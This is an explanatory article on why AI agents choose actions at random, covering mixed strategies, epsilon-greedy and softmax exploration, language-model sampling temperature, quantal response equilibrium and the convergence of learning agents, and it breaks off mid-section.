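# Deliberate randomness in AI agents' choices: effects on convergence, exploitation, prediction and oversight

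## What does it mean for an AI agent to choose at random on purpose?

An AI agent is a program that takes actions towards a goal, such as calling a tool, editing a file, placing a bid or making a move in a game. Most current agents are built around a language model. Many of them assign probabilities to several actions, with higher probabilities for better ones, and then choose one at random according to those probabilities instead of always taking the action with the highest estimated value. Such an agent may act differently on two runs of the same problem even when it is working correctly. Designers have several unrelated reasons for building agents this way. This design choice affects other agents that learn alongside them, adversaries who try to exploit them, and overseers, meaning the people or systems responsible for predicting, checking and correcting what an agent does.

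### Games, payoffs and mixed strategies

Most of the vocabulary comes from game theory. A game consists of players, a list of actions for each player, and payoffs, which are numbers that measure how good each combination of actions is for each player. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first player, called the matcher, wins 1 from the other if the sides match and loses 1 to the other if they differ. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain always equals the other's loss.

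Suppose the second player shows heads 70% of the time. The matcher then earns an average of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4 per round by showing heads, and −0.4 by showing tails. Heads is her best response, the action with the highest expected payoff given what the other player does. The second player's 70/30 split is a mixed strategy, a probability distribution over actions that a player uses to pick an action at random. The action picked in a given round is the draw.

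A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. Many games have one without randomness. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the prisoner's dilemma as an example. Two players who both cooperate get 3 each, two who both defect get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whether the other cooperates (5 rather than 3) or defects (1 rather than 0), so both defect without randomizing.

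Matching pennies has no stable outcome of that kind. If both players show heads, the second player does better by switching to tails. The matcher then does better by switching to tails too, the second player switches back to heads, and the matcher follows, which returns them to where they started. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses heads or tails with equal probability, for an average payoff of 0. A learning program that can only represent deterministic behaviour cannot represent this solution, and Garrido-Merchán warns engineers that it will keep cycling for as long as they train it.

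Mixing helps in this game only because the other player can notice a pattern. The expected payoff of a mixed strategy is the average of the payoffs of the actions in it, so against a fixed opponent no mixture beats its best action. Against a half-and-half opponent, a matcher would do as well by always showing heads as by mixing, until the opponent noticed.

Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain a draw is to someone who already knows the distribution. It is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all the actions, where p is each action's probability. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the 70/30 player described above has 0.88 bits, a 90/10 coin has about 0.47, and a two-headed coin has 0.

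### Where the randomness comes from

When an AI agent's choices vary between runs, at least three different processes inside it could be the cause, and an observer who sees only the variation can't tell which.

One kind of deliberate randomness is strategic mixing, in which an agent randomises so that its opponent can't predict its move, as in matching pennies. A poker program does this when it bluffs with a certain share of its weak hands. The probabilities come from an analysis of the game, and an opponent can exploit errors in them.

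Another is built-in smoothing, where the randomness is unrelated to any opponent. A program that learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning) has to try actions it currently rates as inferior, or it will never discover that a rating is wrong. Some training methods also add a bonus to the agent's reward for high entropy. The best behaviour under that bonus is a softmax rule, which, as Garrido-Merchán points out, game theorists also use to model human error. Language models that sample their words belong here too.

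The last is accidental variation. Computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the order of the arithmetic. According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a server under heavier load groups more requests together, which changes that order, so the same prompt can produce different text even with sampling off. In *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), the resulting shifts were significant for token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 or 1.

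Strategic mixing and built-in smoothing are deliberate because somebody chose a rule that produces them, whereas accidental randomness is unchosen and nobody can write down its probabilities in advance. Unlike with strategic mixing, designers do not pick a smoothed agent's probabilities to keep an opponent guessing. The agent may happen to be hard to guess, but there is no reason to expect its probabilities to be the right ones for that purpose.

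### Uniform mistakes and graded mistakes

Two smoothing rules are the most common in reinforcement learning, and they lead to very different mistakes. Suppose a coding agent has three options for fixing a bug. A clean fix is worth 10, a clumsy fix that works is worth 9, and an attempted fix that deletes the user's data is worth 0.

An epsilon-greedy agent takes the best action with probability 1 − ε and picks uniformly among all the actions with probability ε. This is the most common policy, according to *Slow Feature Analysis on Markov Chains from Goal-Directed Behavior* (2025). With ε at 0.3, the agent picks the clean fix 80% of the time, because the random pick can also land on it, and each of the other two 10% of the time.

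In softmax choice, also known as Boltzmann choice, each point of payoff lost divides an action's probability by the same factor. A setting called the precision, written λ, determines that factor. If the factor is 4, the clumsy fix is a quarter as likely as the clean one, and the destructive one is about a million (4¹⁰) times less likely than the clean one.

| | Value | Epsilon-greedy (ε = 0.3) | Softmax (factor 4 per point) |
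|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fix | 10 | 80% | 80% |
| Clumsy fix | 9 | 10% | 20% |
| Deletes the data | 0 | 10% | about 1 in 1.3 million |
| Average payoff | | 8.9 | 9.8 |
| Entropy | | 0.92 bits | 0.72 bits |

Both agents stray from the best action one time in five. The epsilon-greedy agent loses 1.1 points on average by straying, while the softmax agent loses 0.2 because nearly all its mistakes are small. This larger loss is the usual complaint about epsilon-greedy. *Reannealing of Decaying Exploration Based On Heuristic Measure in Deep Q-Network* (2020) describes the rule as wasteful because the agent keeps trying actions it has already tried many times and can be confident are bad. People still use epsilon-greedy because it is simple and works well enough in practice. A hybrid rule, listed as Max-Boltzmann in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), takes the best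 action with probability 1 − ε and makes a softmax draw otherwise, but it has two settings to tune instead of one.

The table makes softmax look better than it is in one respect, though, because it assumes that the agent has the values right. If the agent wrongly rates the destructive fix at 9, the softmax probabilities become 67%, 17% and 17%, and the agent deletes the data one time in six. The epsilon-greedy agent, which treats all the lower-rated actions alike, still does it one time in ten. Softmax makes an action rarer the worse the agent estimates it to be, so it doesn't protect an agent that has misjudged a disaster.

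### How a language model draws a token

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Software called the decoder then picks a token according to these probabilities, using a pseudorandom generator. This is an algorithm whose output looks random but is fully determined by a starting number called the seed. The decoder adds the token to the text, and the process repeats.

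In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) use the example of a customer-support agent deciding how to handle a refund dispute. They reduce the vocabulary to four tokens, each naming an action, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. A real model would split these names into smaller pieces, and two runs would diverge at the first piece that differed. The model divides the scores by a number called the sampling temperature before applying the softmax, so a low temperature widens the gaps between scores and a high one narrows them.

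| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask to clarify | Deny request | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% | 0.69 bits |
| 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% | 1.39 bits |
| 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% | 1.78 bits |

To draw at temperature 1, the decoder lays the four probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and generates a random number in that range. A number below 0.637 gives a lookup, one from 0.637 to 0.839 gives an escalation, and so on. In a chatbot, a different token may change only the phrasing, but here it means a different tool call, which returns different information and so changes what the model reads from then on.

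Temperature never changes the ranking of tokens, but it proportionally changes the chances of unlikely tokens the most. Going from 0.5 to 2 roughly halves the chance of a lookup and makes a denial about a hundred times more likely. At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so software usually takes the top token every time instead. Two other common settings exclude unlikely tokens entirely. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Softmax choice always leaves every action some chance, but with k = 3 the support agent could never draw the denial token.

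Language models use the same formula as the reinforcement learner, but their scores reflect how strongly training has taught the model to continue the text with each token. These scores need not match what an action is worth, so sampling temperature doesn't measure how sharply the model pursues its payoffs. Temperature also applies to each token separately, while an action may take dozens of tokens to write out.

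Until recently, anyone who built an agent on a commercial model could set the temperature, but that control is disappearing in frontier models. In November 2025 Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommended leaving it at 1.0, since lower values might cause looping or worse results on mathematics and reasoning. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove the temperature setting from any request that has reasoning switched on, and GPT-6 Astra has no option to switch reasoning off. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* instructs developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the previous version, Fable 5.1, accepts either a temperature of 1.0 or no temperature setting on Amazon's cloud service. The randomness in these models is therefore deliberate, but it is chosen by the model's developer rather than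 the company that deploys the agent.

### What an observer can know

How random an agent looks depends on what the observer knows. Hydari and Iqbal show this with two formulas. In the first, the state of the pseudorandom generator is left open, so the model's output is a sample from a distribution. The second fixes that state, along with the model's weights, the text it reads, the decoding settings and the numerical conditions, which together determine the output with certainty. An observer can therefore know the draw, only the distribution, or neither.

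Matching pennies shows how much more a matcher gains from knowing each draw than from knowing only the probabilities. Suppose the second player again shows heads 70% of the time. A matcher who knows each draw in advance wins 1 every round. One who knows only the 70/30 split shows heads every time and averages 0.4. One who knows neither and tosses a coin averages 0, though she can move towards 0.4 by watching the second player's choices. If the second player switches to 50/50, the matcher gains nothing from knowing the split but still wins 1 a round if she knows each draw.

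An overseer of the support agent is in much the same position, except that everyone would presumably like her to guess right. With the seed and all the other conditions, she can compute the next action exactly. With only the distribution at temperature 1, her best guess is a lookup, which is right 64% of the time. Her chance of predicting every action in a task falls quickly as the task gets longer. If the agent faced twenty such decisions in a row, it would take the top option every time in only about one of 8,300 attempts, even though that is the most likely sequence. She still knows that a denial has a 1.9% chance at each decision, and can prepare for it.

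An observer who knows neither the draw nor the distribution has to estimate the probabilities from past behaviour, which can easily miss rare actions. Ten trial runs of the refund decision would include no denials 82% of the time, and a hundred runs would include none 14% of the time. Outside customers are usually in this position. When OpenAI doesn't let a request to a GPT-6 model set the temperature, it doesn't let that request ask for token probabilities either.

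Hiding the draw from an opponent may also hide it from the overseer. Does this kind of randomness help agents that learn against one another settle on an outcome, and if so, which one? How well does it protect an agent from an adversary who has worked out the distribution, and how much does the agent give up for that protection? What can an overseer still predict, infer or check afterwards if she cannot see the draw and may not see the distribution either?

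## How does smoothed best response work, and what is a quantal response equilibrium?

A smoothed best response gives every action some probability and gives better actions more. The softmax agent in the bug-fixing example followed the most common version, which economists call the logit rule. If u(a) is the expected payoff of action a, the agent chooses a with probability

P(a) = exp(λu(a)) / Σ exp(λu(b)),

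where exp(x) means e (about 2.718) to the power x and the sum runs over all the available actions b. Dividing one action's probability by another's leaves exp(λ × the difference in payoff). The coding agent's factor of 4 per point therefore corresponds to a precision of λ = ln 4, or about 1.39, where ln is the natural logarithm.

*Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) gives two reasons for using exponentials instead of choosing each action in proportion to its payoff. Proportional choice doesn't work with negative payoffs, and adding the same amount to every payoff changes its probabilities. For payoffs of 10, 9 and 0, the probabilities are 53%, 47% and 0%, but adding 100 to each payoff changes them to 34%, 34% and 31%. The logit rule depends only on the differences between payoffs, so adding 100 to each has no effect. It does depend on the units, because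 multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten. A value of λ is therefore meaningful only for a given payoff scale.

### Shocks, bonuses and costs

The original derivation assumes an agent that always picks the action that looks best but misjudges payoffs. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, brought this idea into game theory from the statistics of individual choice. The agent perceives each action's payoff plus a random shock ε(a)/λ, drawn independently each time, and takes the action with the highest total. With two actions whose true payoffs are u₁ and u₂, the agent picks the first whenever ε₂ − ε₁ is less than λ(u₁ − u₂).

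The choice probabilities depend on how the shocks are distributed. The logit rule comes from the extreme-value distribution, under which the chance of a shock below x is exp(−exp(−x)). Picking the action with the highest λu(a) + ε(a) is the same as picking the one with the lowest exp(−λu(a) − ε(a)). For an extreme-value shock, exp(−ε(a)) behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens once a minute on average. Multiplying it by exp(−λu(a)) makes it the waiting time for an event that happens exp(λu(a)) times a minute on average. The agent therefore takes the action whose event happens first. The probability that a given event happens first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the logit formula.

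Normally distributed shocks give a similar S-shaped curve called probit, but not every kind of shock gives sensible behaviour. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) gives an example with payoffs of 1 and 2, in which the shock to the worse option is +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 otherwise. The shock averages zero, but the agent picks the worse option 90% of the time. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) shows that without restrictions on the shocks, the theory can fit any behaviour in any game of this kind. Requiring the shocks to be independent and identically distributed across actions removes the problem.

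The logit rule also follows from an assumption with no errors in it. Suppose the agent maximises its average payoff plus 1/λ times the entropy of its mixed strategy. (Entropy here uses natural logarithms, so it is 0.693 times the number of bits.) If the agent moves a sliver of probability from action b to action a, its average payoff changes at the rate u(a) − u(b) and its entropy at the rate ln P(b) − ln P(a). At the best mixture no such move helps, so

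u(a) − u(b) = (ln P(a) − ln P(b)) / λ.

Rearranging this gives P(a)/P(b) = exp(λ(u(a) − u(b))), which is the logit rule again. Some reinforcement learning methods add the same bonus to an agent's reward. An agent trained to the optimum with this bonus follows the logit rule by design, not because it failed to optimise.

Economists also interpret the bonus as a penalty for precise choice, called a control cost. In Flynn and Sastry (2021), *Strategic Mistakes*, this penalty grows as agents concentrate their choices more sharply. An entropy-based penalty gives logit probabilities, while other penalties give other rules, including some under which the agent never takes certain bad actions. *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (2025) derives the logit form from axioms, without shocks, bonuses or control costs. The main axiom is that a player who faces two unrelated games at once treats each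 separately. Exponentials fit this axiom because exp(λ(x + y)) = exp(λx) × exp(λy), so when payoffs add, probabilities multiply, as they do for independent choices.

Since all these explanations lead to the same choice probabilities, nobody can tell from an agent's choices alone whether it misjudges payoffs, is rewarded for varying its choices or is saving effort.

### What smoothing costs

An agent that follows the logit rule with n actions loses at most ln(n)/λ on average, compared with always taking the best one. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove this while studying a user who takes advice from several misaligned AI systems and then makes a logit choice. Write Z for the sum in the logit formula. Taking logarithms of the formula gives u(a) = (ln P(a) + ln Z)/λ. Averaging over the agent's draws turns this into

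average payoff = (ln Z − entropy) / λ.

Z is at least its largest term, exp(λ × the best payoff), so ln Z is at least λ times the best payoff. The loss is therefore at most the entropy divided by λ. The entropy is at most ln n, which it reaches when all n actions are equally likely.

For the coding agent, the bound is ln 3 / 1.39, or 0.79 points, and the actual loss was 0.2. The bound grows with the number of actions, and so can the loss. Suppose there were another 1,024 possible fixes, each worth 5. Each would be 4⁵ = 1,024 times less likely than the clean fix, but together they would be just as likely. The agent would then choose the clean fix only 44% of the time and lose 2.3 points on average, and the bound would be 5.0. In a language model with a huge vocabulary, the probabilities of the many unlikely tokens add up in the same way, unless top-k or top-p sampling removes those tokens.

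In exchange for this loss, the agent becomes less sensitive to small errors in its payoff estimates. An exact best response can flip from one action to another when an estimate moves from 5.00 to 5.01. Collina and colleagues also prove that, under the logit rule, errors of at most ε change each probability by a factor of at most exp(2λε). For errors of up to 0.1 points, the maximum factor is 1.3 at λ = 1.39 and 7.4 at λ = 10. Smoothing does not protect against a large error, such as rating the data-deleting fix at 9.

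Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that Nash equilibria have the same weakness as best responses. An arbitrarily small error in estimated payoffs can cause a large change in the selected equilibrium, and learning programs' estimates always contain some error.

### When everyone smooths at once

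So far the payoffs have been fixed, but in a game they depend on what the other players do. If the matcher's opponent shows heads 70% of the time, heads is worth 0.4 to her on average and tails −0.4. Garrido-Merchán calculates that under the logit rule she shows heads 69% of the time at λ = 1 and 98% at λ = 5. An opponent who also smooths would then show tails more often, which would change her payoffs again.

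A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a set of mixed strategies at which this adjustment stops, because each player's probabilities are already a smoothed best response to the others'. With the logit rule, every player's probabilities satisfy the same formula, with u(a) calculated from the others' equilibrium strategies. In matching pennies, both players choosing heads half the time is a QRE at any precision, because heads and tails then have the same expected payoff.

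McKelvey and Palfrey proved that a QRE always exists. The players' logit rules turn any combination of mixed strategies into another combination, and small changes in the input produce small changes in the output. The possible combinations form a closed, bounded set that contains every weighted average of its members. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem therefore guarantees that the rules leave at least one combination unchanged, and that combination is a QRE.

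A game may have more than one QRE. In an example from the 2018 primer by Goeree and colleagues, two players choose between high and low effort, and extra effort is wasted unless both make it. If the other player chooses high effort with probability p, the expected payoff from high effort is p − 0.4 more than from low effort. At λ = 1, the only logit QRE has each player choosing high effort 53% of the time. At λ = 10, there are three, in which each player chooses high effort about 2%, 33% and 99.7% of the time.

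At λ = 0, every player chooses uniformly at random, whatever the payoffs. As λ goes to infinity, QREs approach Nash equilibria. If an action stays worse than another by at least some fixed amount d, its probability is at most exp(−λd) times the other's. That bound goes to zero, so only best responses have positive probability in the limit. Not every Nash equilibrium is such a limit. McKelvey and Palfrey show that in almost all games the logit version selects one.

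At any finite λ, a QRE differs from a Nash equilibrium in two main ways. The first is that players sometimes choose an action that is worse than another whatever the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting always gives a higher payoff, but at λ = 1 each player cooperates 23% of the time. Goeree and colleagues show that the QRE at λ = 0.4 comes close to the 20–25% cooperation rates observed in one laboratory version of the game. They acknowledge that QRE can produce any cooperation rate below half in a prisoner's dilemma, so this close fit is weak evidence for the theory.

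Nash equilibrium and QRE also differ in how players mix. In a Nash equilibrium, a player who mixes must be indifferent between the actions in the mixture. The player's probabilities are those that keep the opponent indifferent, so they depend on the opponent's payoffs. In a QRE, a player's own payoffs also affect how often it takes each action.

### A lopsided game

The following zero-sum game shows how large this effect can be. Row chooses Up or Down, Column chooses Left or Right, and the table gives what Column pays Row.

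| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 9 | 0 |
| Down | 0 | 1 |

Row chooses Up with probability p, and Column chooses Left with probability q. Row earns 9q on average from Up and 1 − q from Down, so Up is better by 10q − 1. Column loses 9p on average from Left and 1 − p from Right, so Left is better for Column by 1 − 10p. Both advantages are zero when p and q are 0.1, which is the Nash equilibrium. Row then averages 9 × 0.1 = 0.9, the value of the game. Row chooses Up only 10% of the time, despite the possible payoff of 9, because if Row chose it more often, Column would always choose Right and Up would earn nothing.

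The Nash equilibrium isn't a QRE at any finite precision. With p and q at 0.1 both players are indifferent, and a smoothing player who is indifferent between two actions picks each half the time. The QRE has to satisfy

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(10q − 1))) and q = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(1 − 10p))).

The solution has no simple formula, but a spreadsheet can find it. For each trial value of p, the spreadsheet calculates Column's q and then Row's reply to that q. If the reply is higher than the trial p, the next trial should be higher, and otherwise lower. A higher p always leads to a lower reply, so exactly one p equals the reply it leads to.

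At λ = 1 that value is 0.3866. Left is then worse for Column by 10 × 0.3866 − 1 = 2.866, so q = 1 / (1 + exp(2.866)) = 1/18.57 = 0.0539. This makes Up worse for Row by 1 − 0.539 = 0.461, so p = 1 / (1 + exp(0.461)) = 0.387, which matches the starting value after rounding. The other rows come from the same calculation. This search does not show that two learning agents would reach the same point by adjusting to each other.

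| λ | Up | Left | Row's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 2.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.586 | 0.274 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.515 | 0.112 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.387 | 0.054 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.124 | 0.080 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.102 | 0.098 | 0.90 |
| Nash | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.90 |

At λ = 1, Row chooses Up nearly four times as often as at Nash because Up is never much worse than Down. Down yields at most 1 point, so Up is never worse by more than 1 point, even if Column never chooses Left. At λ = 1, an action that is worse by 1 point still has a probability of 1 / (1 + e), or 27%. For Row to choose Up only 10% of the time, as at Nash, Up would have to be worse by ln 9 ≈ 2.2 points, which is impossible in this game. At λ = 10, a disadvantage of 0.22 points is enough, so Row gets much closer to Nash.

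Column has more to lose from a mistake, because it can lose 9 by choosing Left. At λ = 1, Row chooses Up so often that Column plays Left with only about half its Nash probability, which is why Up earns so little. Row's average payoff drops to 0.77, although it could guarantee 0.9 by playing the Nash mixture. At λ = 0.5, Row averages more than 0.9, because Column still chooses Left 11% of the time while Row chooses Up more than half the time.

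People show the same tendency, which economists call the own-payoff effect. Goeree and colleagues describe a version of matching pennies in which Row gets 10 for a match on heads but only 2 for a match on tails. In the Nash equilibrium, Row still chooses heads half the time, because Column's payoffs are symmetric. In the laboratory, people playing Row choose heads more often. A logit QRE with the same precision for both players predicts this increase, though it doesn't match the observed frequencies exactly.

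### Decisions that take many steps

An agent working through a task makes a series of choices, and the value of each depends on what the agent will do later. Reinforcement learning normally handles this with the Bellman equation. The value of an action in a given state, written Q, is the immediate reward plus the average value of the next state, usually discounted a little for delay. The value of a state is the largest Q among its actions. You can calculate these values by starting at the end of the task and working backwards to the first choice.

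The soft Bellman equation replaces the largest Q with a soft maximum:

value of a state = (1/λ) ln Σ exp(λQ(a)).

The agent then chooses an action by applying the logit rule to the Qs. Garrido-Merchán shows that an agent maximising payoff plus the entropy bonus gets the soft maximum, and that the many-step version of logit QRE reduces to this equation when there is only one agent.

The soft value includes the bonus, so it can mislead anyone who reads it as a forecast of payoff. Garrido-Merchán gives an example with three actions whose Qs are 1, 0.5 and 0. At λ = 1 the soft value is 1.68, higher than any action's payoff, while the agent's average payoff is 0.66. Raising λ to 10 lowers the soft value to 1.0007 and raises the average payoff to 0.997. An engineer who raised λ during training would therefore see the soft value fall while the agent improved.

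The bonus also makes the agent more likely to choose states with more options. Suppose λ = 1 and an agent can either stop for a payoff of 1 or carry on to a state with four actions, each with a payoff of 0.5. Carrying on is worth 0.5 + ln 4 ≈ 1.89 by the soft Bellman equation, so the agent carries on 71% of the time. If the agent smoothed its choices but valued the next state by ordinary expected payoff, it would carry on only 38% of the time.

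Economists value later states by their ordinary expected payoff. McKelvey and Palfrey set out this approach in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998), which treats each decision as if a separate noisy agent made it. Players allow for later mistakes, including their own, but do not count randomness as a benefit.

Those later mistakes can change the first move. In the centipede game, two players take turns to either end the game or pass. The payoffs, in cents, are (40, 10) if the game ends at the first turn, (20, 80) at the second, (160, 40) at the third, (80, 320) at the fourth, and (640, 160) if everybody passes. The second player does better by ending the game at the fourth turn than by passing, so the first player should end it at the third, and so on back to the start. In every Nash equilibrium the game ends at the first turn. In the experiment that Goeree and colleagues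 describe, only 7% of first players ended it there, and the shares who ended it at the second, third and fourth turns were 38%, 64% and 75% of the players at each turn.

They fit these numbers with a relative of the logit rule, in which probabilities are proportional to payoffs raised to the power λ, with λ = 1.16. At the last turn, the second player chooses between 320 and 160, and under this rule ends the game 69% of the time. Passing one turn earlier is therefore worth 0.69 × 80 + 0.31 × 640, or about 253 on average, to the first player. Ending the game there is worth only 160, so the first player does so 37% of the time. The same reasoning gives 27% for the second turn and 16% for the first. The fit is rough, especially at the third turn, but it reproduces the steady rise in how often people end the game.

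### Noise in actions and noise in beliefs

In a QRE, each player knows exactly how likely the others are to take each action, but its own choices are noisy, so it doesn't always choose the best reply. Friedman (2022), in *Stochastic Equilibria*, puts the noise in players' beliefs instead. In a noisy belief equilibrium, each player always takes the best action given its beliefs about the others, but those beliefs vary at random around the truth.

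Suppose Row and Column in the lopsided game each look at five random past moves by the other and take the best reply to what they saw. Up is the better action if Column chooses Left more than 10% of the time, so Row goes Up if it saw Left even once. Column chooses Left only if it never saw Up. These two rules are consistent with each other when Row chooses Up 38% of the time and Column chooses Left 9% of the time. Row overplays Up about as much as in the QRE at λ = 1, but always takes the action it believes is better. Friedman treats this kind of sampling as an approximate case of noisy belief equilibrium. He also proves that in any single game of the matching-pennies type, the general forms of QRE and noisy belief equilibrium put the same restrictions on behaviour, so data from one such game can't distinguish them.

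Other comparisons can tell the theories apart. If the only noise is in beliefs, no player ever cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is best whatever the player believes. The theories also differ when all the payoffs in the lopsided game are multiplied by ten. The five-move samplers behave exactly as before, because their best replies are the same, but logit players with λ = 1 behave as if λ were 10 and play Up 12% of the time instead of 39%.

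The experimental evidence on stakes is mixed. Friedman cites studies that found no effect of stakes in asymmetric matching pennies and several other kinds of game, and others that found an effect in centipede and ultimatum games. In his own comparison, the logit version of QRE and a similar version of noisy belief equilibrium fit individual games about equally well, but noisy belief equilibrium fit better across games with different stakes.

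A program that uses the logit formula responds to the scale of its rewards exactly as the formula implies, however people respond to scale. If an engineer multiplies the rewards by ten and leaves λ unchanged, the program's choices become far less random. But an AI agent can have noise in what it has learned about its opponents as well as in its actions. If it learned about them from a few rounds of play, raising λ until it always takes the top-rated action removes only the noise in its actions, and its choices will still vary with the rounds it happened to see.

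## Does randomness help learning agents settle down?

Smoothing agents would stay at a QRE, but agents that learn by adjusting to each other have to reach it first. Agents that don't smooth often fail to settle. In the lopsided game, as in matching pennies, players who best-respond to each other's last move cycle through all four combinations of actions. Each player uses each action half the time, although the Nash probabilities of Up and Left are each 10%. Row averages 2.5, compared with the game's value of 0.9.

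### Averages can settle while play does not

Agents with longer memories do better in one sense. In fictitious play, an old model of learning, each player best responds to the frequencies of all the opponent's past actions. Row therefore plays Up whenever Left makes up more than 10% of Column's past moves. If Row starts with Up and Column with Left, and each repeats its last action when tied, Row plays Up for 11 rounds, Down for 112, Up for 28 and Down for 267. After these 418 rounds, Row has played Up 9.3% of the time and Column has played Left 10.0% of the time.

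The averages are close to the Nash equilibrium, but neither player ever randomizes. Row takes one action for a long stretch and then switches, and the stretches get longer. The general reason, according to the survey *Algorithms in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), is that a best response is almost always a single action, so players who take exact best responses can't settle on a mixed strategy.

Researchers call these two kinds of success average-iterate and last-iterate convergence. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) reviews the classic results on averages. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages of fictitious play converge to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game, and Monderer and Shapley proved the same in 1996 for games in which all players receive the same payoff. In 1964, Lloyd Shapley found a game where even the averages keep cycling.

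Last-iterate convergence matters more to anyone dealing with the agents today, because it concerns their current behavior. It is usually harder to achieve, but *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives a general way to get it from average-iterate convergence. The method converts a learning rule whose average strategies converge into a new rule that uses those averages as its strategy in each round. It works in all two-player games with finitely many actions and in some larger ones. An agent built this way would draw its action from its mixed strategy each round, with about a 10% chance of playing Up.

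### What agents cannot learn without knowing each other's payoffs

Most learning agents adjust using what others do and what they themselves earn, without knowing what the others want. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call such learning uncoupled. They consider smooth, deterministic rules that run in continuous time and depend only on the current strategies, and prove that no uncoupled rule of this kind converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. The proof doesn't assume that players seek higher payoffs.

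One of their proofs uses three players in a circle. Each has two actions and earns 1 for choosing differently from the next player. In the only equilibrium, all three choose each action half the time. Suppose player 3's payoffs change slightly, so that mismatching with one action earns a little more than with the other. Player 3 is trying to mismatch player 1, so player 1's equilibrium probability must shift to a new value y to keep player 3 indifferent. The other two still choose each action half the time.

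A rule that always finds the equilibrium must keep player 1 at y. Player 1's payoffs are the same as before, and an uncoupled rule can't depend on player 3's payoffs, so player 1 must also stay at y in the original game whenever the other two mix evenly. This holds for every y near one half, so if player 1 drifts slightly away from one half, its rule won't move it back. The same is true of the other two players.

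A standard stability calculation uses eigenvalues, which are numbers that describe how small disturbances grow or shrink. Their sum equals the sum of the players' effects on themselves, which is zero here. Disturbances die out only if every eigenvalue has a negative real part, which is impossible if the eigenvalues sum to zero.

The theorem does not rule out success in particular families of games. In a two-player zero-sum game, for instance, a player who knows their own payoffs also knows the other player's. Uncoupled rules can also reach correlated equilibria, in which a shared signal may coordinate the players' actions.

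Random experimentation can also get around the problem. In *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006), players look only at the last two rounds. If everyone repeated their actions and a player's own action was a best response, that player keeps it. Otherwise the player picks uniformly at random. In every game that has an equilibrium in which no one randomizes, play under this rule eventually reaches one. No such rule works in general if players remember only one round. For mixed equilibria, in which players may randomize, a longer but limited memory of past play can make the long-run frequencies of play approach an equilibrium. Making the round-by-round probabilities approach one takes a more elaborate kind of memory.

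This search relies on luck, though, and can be very slow. If ten players have two actions each and all choose uniformly at random, they hit a single equilibrium once in 1,024 rounds on average. They have to hit it twice in a row, which takes about a million rounds.

Smoothing gets around the theorem differently, by giving up on reaching the Nash equilibrium exactly. In the altered three-player game, player 1 is indifferent between its actions at the new equilibrium, and an indifferent logit player goes back to choosing each action half the time. Player 1 therefore misses the equilibrium, but it now has its own tendency to return to an even mix, which it lacked without smoothing.

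### Two smoothed learning rules

Smoothed fictitious play replaces the exact best response in fictitious play with a smoothed one. In each round, an agent

1. works out how often the opponent has taken each action so far,
2. calculates the expected payoff of each of its own actions against those frequencies,
3. turns the payoffs into probabilities with the logit rule and draws an action, and
4. adds the opponent's new action to its record.

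Fudenberg and Kreps introduced stochastic fictitious play in 1993. *Stochastic Approximation, Cooperative Dynamics and Supermodular Games* (2010) describes their version as ordinary fictitious play with random shocks to the payoffs, which also produce the logit rule in a single choice. According to *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play in Stochastic Games* (2022), stochastic fictitious play converges to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games and in games of any size where all players receive the same payoff. The *Algorithms in Multi-Agent Systems* survey adds potential games, where a single function tracks every player's gain from switching, and supermodular games, where a higher action by one player makes higher actions more attractive to the others.

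Smooth Q-learning doesn't need a model of the opponent. The agent keeps a running score Q for each of its own actions and updates it by

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × payoff,

where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. It then applies the logit rule to the scores. Old payoffs gradually lose their influence. With α = 0.1, a payoff from ten rounds ago counts about 35% as much as the latest one. In smoothed fictitious play, by contrast, all past rounds count equally, so each new round changes the record less than the one before.

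### How fast the agents can learn

The lopsided game shows how smoothing and speed interact. Suppose that at every update Row and Column each move a fraction η (the step size) of the way from their current mixed strategy to their smoothed best response. With η = 1 they move all the way.

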